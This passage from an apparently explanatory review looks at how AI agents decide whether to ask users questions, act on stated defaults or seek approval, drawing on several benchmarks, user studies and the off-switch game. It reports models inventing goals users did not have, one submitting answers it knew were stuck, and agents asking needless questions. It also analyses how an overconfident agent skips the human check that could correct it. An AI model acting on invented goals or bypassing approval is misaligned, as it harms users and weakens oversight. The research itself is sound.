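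Both models also invented goals. Qwen added at least one goal the person did not have in about 11 per cent of its answers before asking questions and about 36 per cent afterwards. If an agent can spend money, inventing a goal may be worse than missing one. A traveller can still book a hotel if the agent did not realise they wanted one, but an agent that wrongly assumes they want a hotel may already have paid for it.

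## How well current agents ask, and what their questions do to users

An agent that isn't sure whether a traveller wants a hotel can ask before it books one. To do so, it has to notice what it doesn't know and work out whether the answer would change its plan. *From Questions to Decisions* (November 2026) introduced Ask2Decide, a benchmark that tests how well agents do this.

### Facts that change the plan

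Ask2Decide has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and a set of records. An "operator", usually a language model playing the person who made the request, knows several facts that the records lack. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. According to the records, vehicle 1 must return by 11:40, but only the operator knows that it has to be back by 10:00 today.

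The researchers use a solver, a program that finds the best plan mathematically, to work out how much each fact matters. A plan that cannot be carried out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to 1. The value of a fact is then a form of minimax regret:

value of a fact = the smallest loss any plan can guarantee, whether or not the fact is true

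Asking about a fact has no value if the same plan is best in both cases, however important the fact sounds. In one task, which involves blending sweets from several ingredients, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so asking about it would achieve nothing. Asking about maltose would help, because its true price changes the best blend.

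Many of the facts that affect which plan is best are paired with a similar fact that doesn't. For example, Vehicle 2 also has a new deadline, 10:40, but the best plan is the same with or without it. An agent that asked at random would learn both kinds of fact equally often.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan impossible to carry out | Facts that mattered, learned before first plan | Look-alikes, learned before first plan | Final plan impossible to carry out |
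|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 58% |

When the same models had all the facts from the start, only 5 to 28 per cent of their first plans were impossible, so most of the failures came from missing information. The three models that asked regularly learned the facts that mattered only slightly more often than the look-alike facts. On 17 of the larger tasks, that difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 11.2 questions per task on these, and learned 37 per cent of the facts that mattered and 39 per cent of the look-alikes.

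The agents could revise a rejected plan up to twice. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, but revising reduced its failure rate from 98 to 58 per cent. Scoring only the final plan would therefore give the model credit for recovering from mistakes that a question could have prevented.

Ask2Decide is harder than most real work because its operator answers only questions about a specific object. An agent that asks "Is there anything else I should know?" learns nothing, whereas a real dispatcher would probably mention the 10:00 deadline. Stronger models than these four were also available by then, and each model attempted each task only once.

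### Real people and simulated ones

The researchers also had 19 people play the operator, in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43 per cent of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, and often said only that the plan was wrong. An ordinary simulated operator, a language model given the same facts and rules, left out the fact in 7 per cent of its replies.

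Suppose an agent proposes an itinerary with one wrong detail, equally likely to be the airline, the airport, the departure time or the layover. If the traveller only says "no", the agent has a one in four chance of guessing which detail to change. If travellers name the wrong detail 93 per cent of the time, the second itinerary is right 95 per cent of the time. That falls to 68 per cent if they name it 57 per cent of the time.

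The agent's first plan, though, was impossible more often with the simulated operator than with people (49 per cent of runs against 33), while its final plan was impossible slightly less often (6 per cent against 8). Some of this could be chance, but it means researchers can't correct for simulated users by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

*From Questions to Decisions* therefore adjusted the simulated operator to match how people had replied, and used this version for the results in the table. The adjusted operator left out the correcting fact in 48 per cent of replies, and the agent's final plans were about as good as they had been with people. But the people in the study were reading the facts from notes, and the website could show them whether each plan would work. A traveller who dislikes an itinerary may not know why, and could be even less helpful, but would also have more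 reason to explain because it is their own trip.

This matters for methods such as PEP and REVOIR, which were tested only with simulated users. Comparisons between methods may still hold when every method faced the same simulated user. But a method that relies on corrections, as REVOIR does, probably gains the most from a simulated user who explains every mistake. In Gröner and Chiou's study of edited summaries, the benefit appeared only with simulated users.

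### Software and office work

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could at least partly complete and deleted one or two pieces of information from the instructions. They then ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the missing information mattered. This produced 285 tasks in office work, software repair and online tool use, the same three areas as the timing study. The table shows how often three models from late 2025 asked a simulated user for help, and how their success rates changed when they could ask. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

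| Model | Online tools: runs with a question | Online tools: success without and with questions | Software: runs with a question | Software: success without and with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

With online tools, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points when they could ask questions, but GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many. In software repair, asking questions moved GPT-5.2 from the lowest success rate of the three models to the highest, while Claude rarely asked and gained nothing. A model's behavior in one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in another.

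Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's time. Over 300 runs with online tools, it asked 266 questions when told the user was sitting beside it and 124 when told the user was a busy executive. Its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points with the attentive user and 16.7 with the executive. The extra 142 questions added 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the first 124. An agent can apparently adjust how much it asks based on one sentence about the user, but asking less meant missing some useful answers as well as avoiding some unnecessary questions.

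Describing a detail vaguely can be worse than leaving it out. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file", agents often confidently made a wrong assumption, while deleting the detail could make them notice that something was missing. A request for "a reasonable layover" might mislead a booking agent in the same way.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) makes the gaps harder to find. Each of its 300 software and database tasks has three to five problems that the agent can solve only by asking. A database request might mention "quick pit stops" without defining "quick", or be about northern California but name schools in the south. Most of these problems become apparent only after the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 per cent of them when it could look at the database and 11 per cent when it had to ask its questions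 without doing so.

The benchmark also penalises asking too much. *Precision* is the share of an agent's questions that address a real problem, and *recall* is the share of the problems it asks about. The two combine into one score:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five problems has a recall of 80 per cent but a precision of only 8 per cent, so its F1 score is 14.5 per cent.

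In April 2026, four leading models solved 75 to 89 per cent of a set of tasks when given all the information, but only 4 to 24 per cent when they had to decide what to ask. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing, while Claude often recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Newer models do far better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in April.

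All four models from Ask2Decide are on the same leaderboard, with scores between 41.5 and 62.3. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost nothing in Ask2Decide, scored 56.3. It must have asked a good deal to do so, because models solve at most 5 per cent of HiL-Bench tasks without asking. Missing information may be easier to notice in HiL-Bench. An agent that looks for a definition of "quick" will find that there isn't one, but nothing in the ride-planning records shows that 11:40 is out of date. The Melbourne traveller's request is more like the ride-planning case, because "the cheapest flight" looks complete.

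### Questions in everyday use

Benchmarks show what agents do when researchers have planted something to ask about. The best public figures on ordinary work come from Anthropic, which studied 500,000 Claude Code sessions in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became more complex, its stops increased faster than users' interruptions did.

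Only 13 per cent of Claude Code's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent) or to gather test results and other diagnostic information (21 per cent). It also stopped to request passwords or access (12 per cent) and to get approval (11 per cent). Offering a choice can also reveal a preference, so the 13 per cent understates how much Claude Code learns about what users want.

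Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent of interruptions). A question might have prevented some of these interruptions, but the figures don't show how many. They also don't show how many of Claude Code's questions were worth asking. Anthropic notes that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude itself sorted the stops into categories.

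### Training agents to ask

A model can learn to ask better questions if its training rewards them. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model, with a reward of 0.3 points for each question about a real problem and a penalty, which they set at 0.1, for each irrelevant or repeated one. If *p* is the chance that a question is about a real problem, its expected reward is 0.3*p* − 0.1(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 25 per cent. The model also received a reward at the end for the share of problems it found, so a question could be worth asking even when *p* was below 25 per cent.

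The trained model asked better questions and solved more tasks it had not seen before. Training on database tasks also improved its questions about software, and vice versa, so it seems to have learned something more general than which details are usually missing from database tasks.

CollabLLM, a 2025 method by Shirley Wu and colleagues, uses simulated conversations to reward a model's responses based on how the rest of the conversation goes. The reward combines task success, efficiency and user engagement.

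In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on simulated users and then tested it on real ones. They took detailed descriptions of photographs and removed one to 15 details from each. The model asked a simulated user one question per missing detail, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of missing details it recovered.

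Training raised that share from 28 to 78 per cent on new photographs. When neither model could ask questions, the trained model recovered 14 per cent and the original 15 per cent, so the improvement came from asking and using the answers rather than from better guessing.

In the test with real people, 76 participants each tried to recreate six photographs with an image generator. They wrote a request, then answered as many of the model's questions as they liked, up to 15.

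| Average per photograph | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity between the image and the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model brought the image closer to the photograph with fewer questions and in less time, though people had to read and write more. The similarity score compares numerical summaries of the two images, and both gains are small, so people might not notice the difference. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, so they had a fixed, visible goal, unlike a traveller who has not yet decided what matters on a trip.

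The simulation did not predict how real people would decide when to stop. Pranav M R and colleagues had also trained a version on impatient simulated users, who quit at random and became more likely to quit as the conversation went on. This version had no clear advantage even with other impatient simulated users, and the researchers did not test it with people. They suspect that real people stop when they feel they have said enough, which depends on how good the questions are. The trained models were also poor at deciding when to stop asking. When they were allowed to choose, they generally asked too few questions, and the share of missing details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points.

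### What questions do to checking

These training rewards measure how the user's answer affects the agent's work, but a question may also affect how carefully the user checks that work. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people, who each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or planning a trip. The assistant asked half of them two questions before each answer and answered the others straight away.

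Each decision had three parts, and each part had a firm requirement and a preference that the person had not yet stated. One requirement was that a smart lock be installed within a week, and the assistant could ask whether the person wanted to install it themselves. The researchers had written the answers beforehand. Each person saw three answers, one that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, the assistant might respect someone's wish to install the lock themselves but choose one that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could see the requirements on the screen and were told to check the answers against them.

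| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Time spent deciding what to change | 81 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

The differences in time are moderate for this kind of experiment, at about half a standard deviation (0.54 and 0.42). The difference in how often people accepted answers overall, 60 per cent compared with 46 per cent, is slightly smaller at 0.38. People who had answered questions also felt better understood but did not report significantly more trust in the assistant.

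The effect was strongest for mistakes in the parts of the answer the assistant had asked about. Among people who had answered questions, 60 per cent accepted an answer with a mistake in one of those parts, and 23 per cent pointed the mistake out. When the mistake was elsewhere, 43 per cent accepted the answer and 37 per cent pointed the mistake out. Zheng and colleagues suggest that once someone has answered a question about installing the lock and seen the assistant follow their wishes, that part of the decision feels settled, even though the question didn't cover the delivery date.

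With questions, people accepted both correct and wrong answers more often. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so the increase doesn't mean that questions made people worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Overall, people pointed out 30 per cent of the mistakes with questions and 38 per cent without, but that difference was not statistically significant.

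Some of the extra acceptance was probably justified, because an assistant that had asked about a preference followed it, while one that hadn't asked picked an option at random. Requests for changes based on taste fell from 19 to 11 per cent, as they should after a good question. The study can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more suitable answer, though users normally get both together. Participants also didn't have to live with the lock or the flat, and people might check more carefully if they did.

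### Whether time is the right measure of cost

Most of the methods for deciding when to ask treat the cost of a question as the time and trouble of answering it. If questions also make people check less, that cost is incomplete. Counting only time would even make the reduced checking look like a benefit, since participants who had answered questions spent about 46 seconds less on each result. A fuller calculation would be:

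net value of a question = value of information − burden of answering − expected loss from extra mistakes that get through

In the flight example, asking whether money or time mattered more was worth 1.64 points, before subtracting the burden. Suppose one booking in ten has an unrelated mistake, such as the wrong date, and the traveller loses 10 points if they accept the booking. If answering a question makes them 13 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong booking, as in the experiment, the extra expected loss is 0.1 × 0.13 × 10 = 0.13 points, so the question is still well worth asking.

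Asking whether the traveller wanted a window or an aisle seat was worth only 0.1, so with the extra loss included, the agent should not ask, even if answering took no time. But this conclusion depends on the figures used. The difference in how often people pointed out the mistake was smaller and less certain, at 8 points. With that figure, the loss would be 0.08 and the seat question would only just be worth asking. If only one booking in a hundred had such a mistake, the loss would be close to zero on either measure.

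So time alone is too narrow a measure when mistakes are fairly common and expensive and the answer would improve the result only a little. One experiment with invented decisions cannot show how large the effect is for people spending their own money, or whether it fades as they get used to an assistant's questions.

An agent can also reduce this problem without asking less. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it run extra checks on the parts of an answer that it asked the user about, since people are most likely to miss mistakes there. In the lock example, the agent would compare the delivery date with the one-week deadline before showing the answer. It could also tell the user which requirements it has checked, or ask them to compare the plan with the requirements before accepting it. This comparison takes the user effort, so the agent should ask for it only when a mistake would be costly,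 such as a wrong date on a non-refundable ticket.

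## Acting on an uncertain guess: drafts, defaults and reversible steps

An agent that doesn't know which flight the traveller wants can also buy a ticket the traveller can change later. Suppose the airline also sells a refundable fare, which costs more than the cheap ticket but lets the traveller look at the booking that evening and swap it for another. Both types of traveller value this fare at 8.

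| | Price-driven (0.7) | Time-driven (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap flight, long layover | 10 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Direct flight | 6 | 10 | 7.2 |
| Refundable booking | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |

The refundable booking is no traveller's first choice, but it is the best purchase for an agent that has to act at once. Having that option also makes questions less valuable. A fully reliable answer still leads to a utility of 10, so it is now worth 2.0 instead of 2.8. An answer that is right 80 per cent of the time still leads to 8.84 on average, so its value falls from 1.64 to 0.84. If an interruption lowers the traveller's utility by 1, an agent expecting the less reliable answer should have asked before, but now it should make the refundable booking without asking.

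The figure of 8 assumes that the traveller checks the booking before the refund deadline. If the booking is worth only 5 to travellers who forget, because they paid extra for a right they never used, it beats the direct flight only if more than about 73 per cent remember. The agent also needs permission to spend more, because someone who asked for the cheapest flight has not agreed to pay for flexibility.

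### Drafts and options

Showing the traveller an itinerary before buying it commits them to nothing. Tang and colleagues call this assisting, or offering something the user can reject, such as a suggestion or a draft. Acting, by contrast, spends money or changes something outside the conversation. The Melbourne traveller would probably have objected to the long layover if they had seen it in a draft.

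Agents can do the same with longer work. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking can show its plan at the start, so the user can redirect it while it works.

A user may approve a single draft even when they would have preferred an alternative. In the earlier example of a cancelled purchase, having no ticket yet was worth 4 to either type of traveller. If the agent proposes only the direct flight and asks for a yes or no, both types will say yes, because that flight is worth 6 to a price-driven traveller and 10 to the other type. The agent doesn't learn which type it is helping, and a price-driven traveller never hears about the cheaper ticket, which they would have valued at 10. If the agent shows both tickets with their fares and layovers, either type can pick the one they prefer.

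Drafts work badly when people skim them, accept them as good enough, or miss errors through choice blindness. An agent shouldn't treat praise for a draft as permission to buy, which the user has to give separately.

### Stated assumptions

An agent can also tell the user what it is assuming and carry on. In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester. The model should list those in Rochester, New York, and add that the user can say if they meant another Rochester. The user then has to reply only if the guess was wrong.

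For the flight, suppose the agent can't get a refundable fare and writes, "I'll book the direct flight this evening unless you'd rather save money." Let *r* be the share of travellers who read the note in time and correct a wrong guess. The agent could also name the cheap flight as its default. The expected utilities are:

- direct flight as the default: 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × [10*r* + 6(1 − *r*)] = 7.2 + 2.8*r*
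- cheap flight as the default: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10*r* = 7.0 + 3.0*r*

The direct flight is the better default because buying it wrongly does much less harm than wrongly buying the cheap one. The two defaults are equally good only if every traveller reads the note. If half of them read it, the note gives an expected utility of 8.6. A question that always got the right answer but lowered utility by 0.5 would give 9.5. Even if reading the note takes no effort, it does better than the question only if more than 82 per cent of travellers read it.

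An agent can't state an assumption it hasn't noticed. If it took "cheapest" literally, it might not realise it was assuming anything about layovers. Listing every assumption would not help much, since few people would read to the end. The agent should mention the assumptions that would change the booking if they were wrong.

### Reversible steps first

An agent can do much of an errand while it is still unsure what the user wants. It can search for flights, compare them and fill in the passenger's details before it knows whether price or time matters more. OpenAI advises its models to ask questions and do preliminary work at the same time where possible, so the user doesn't have to wait.

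In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters they don't read and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI recommends that the assistant offer to show the list of newsletters first, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. OpenAI prefers steps that the assistant can undo itself to steps that the user would have to undo. Before an irreversible step, it suggests making a backup, doing a trial run or recording how to repair the damage.

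Several steps that are each easy to undo can be hard to undo together. If the agent books a flight and a hotel and moves a meeting, all on one wrong assumption, the traveller may be able to reverse each step, but has to make three changes and apologise to a colleague. Waiting can also cost the traveller money, because fares can rise in the meantime.

### Approval prompts

Many agents ask for permission before each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate does not prove that users are careless. But 62 per cent of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told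 the program not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

An experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through, it changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

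These testers' own work wasn't at risk, and people might read commands more carefully when it is. Anthropic also published the results to justify a product decision. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action in place of the user, and it blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It looks mainly for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. It may be much better than most users at preventing a database from being deleted, but it can't determine whether this traveller would mind 14 hours in an airport.

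If the agent asked for approval at every step of a 125-step errand, the traveller would answer 124 prompts before reaching the payment. After that many prompts, the testers were catching about one dangerous command in twenty. Asking only before the payment avoids this fatigue, but even early in a session the testers caught only about one in six.

The content of the prompt probably matters too. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. Users may find a plan easier to judge than a command because it describes what they will get. Plans may also be wrong more often than routine commands, so the difference may not be due only to how closely users pay attention.

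ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026) announced in November, requires the user's approval just before payment. The user reviews the merchant, items, total and card, then authorises the purchase with their face or fingerprint. This would have given the Washington Post writer a chance to stop the purchase of the $31 eggs. For a flight, the approval screen would also need to show the layover.

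### The off-switch game

An agent that wants to serve the user has a reason of its own to let the user stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, showed this with a small assistance game between a human and a robot. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act at once, in a way that prevents the human from stopping it.
- Propose the action and wait. The human then allows it or switches the robot off.
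- Switch itself off.

Let *U* be the utility of the action to the human, with switching off worth 0. The human knows *U* but the robot has only probabilities for it. A rational human allows the action when *U* is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative. Waiting therefore keeps the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0. Compared with the better of the other two options, the robot gains the smaller of these amounts:

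- P(*U* > 0) × average benefit when *U* is positive
- P(*U* < 0) × average loss when *U* is negative

Suppose the agent is considering buying the cheap flight. Having no ticket is worth 4, so *U* is 10 − 4 = 6 for a price-driven traveller and 0 − 4 = −4 for a time-driven one. Buying at once gives 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.0. Proposing the ticket and waiting gives 0.7 × 6 = 4.2, because a time-driven traveller will refuse it. The gain of 1.2 is a value of information, like the gain from asking a question.

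The argument requires that the agent be uncertain about what the user wants and that the user's decisions depend on what is good for them. Occasional mistakes by the user do little harm. If the traveller is noisily rational, with β at 0.5 as in the earlier examples, waiting still gains 0.86. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler's decision to press the switch would be weak evidence about the driving.

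Approving almost everything is a milder form of the same problem. If travellers approved 97 per cent of tickets whatever was in them, waiting would be worth 0.97 × 3.0 = 2.91, slightly less than buying at once. If time-driven travellers refused the bad ticket as rarely as the testers refused dangerous commands, and price-driven travellers never refused it, waiting would gain only 0.16. The traveller also has to know *U*. If the prompt showed the fare but not the layover, both types would approve.

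Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyzed how human mistakes affect the result for only one kind of mistake, and only when the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

The harder problem is overconfidence. As the agent becomes surer of the user's preferences, it gains less from waiting. If it is 99 per cent sure that the traveller is price-driven, the gain is only 0.04, and a small delay would outweigh that. An agent that reached that confidence by misreading old bookings would therefore skip the check that could correct it. This is a good reason to require approval before irreversible purchases, rather than letting the agent calculate whether approval is worthwhile.

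### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec requires an agent to work within an agreed *scope of autonomy*, which covers what it may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user asks the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant lists the dates, the hotel area and a budget of $4,000, says it will assume the user prefers non-stop flights, and asks for corrections. The user then approves the whole plan at once. OpenAI warns that if the scope is so narrow that the agent constantly needs confirmation, users could learn to confirm automatically.

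OpenAI tells its models to look for missing information themselves first, then weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. For example, a model should ask a question when a user requests a Valentine's card, because a generic card would be of little use, but not when a user requests a translation of some code. This advice is a "guideline", which the context can override. Neither users nor developers can override the "root" rule that an agent may not go beyond the scope of a request without approval, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. Steps that the request logically requires need no separate approval, but steps it does not clearly imply do.

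These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026 and listed no changes to these rules, though it also mentioned some small edits.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and behaviour the company wants from its models, generally favours good judgement applied in context over clear rules. Anthropic wants Claude to understand the reasons for its guidance so that Claude can handle unanticipated situations, though the company accepts that rules can make a model more predictable. Anthropic wrote the constitution primarily for Claude, while OpenAI wrote its Model Spec primarily for people, who can use it to tell whether a model's behaviour is intended.

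The companies' approaches are closer in practice than this suggests. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's advice on side effects as considerations to balance against finishing the task quickly, with no mechanical rule for balancing them. OpenAI also expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on skills that rules can't fully capture, such as avoiding bad surprises and keeping track of what the user intends. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

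OpenAI's rules leave the model to estimate how likely its guess is to be wrong, how much a mistake would matter and how much a question would annoy the user. When doubt remains, the model should make assumptions acceptable in every plausible case, which favours the refundable booking if the traveller has authorised the fare. It should also assume users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want. This default would help the traveller in Melbourne, since most people would object to an extremely long layover. It is less helpful to a traveller who would happily spend the night in an airport to save $400 and may have to say so each time.
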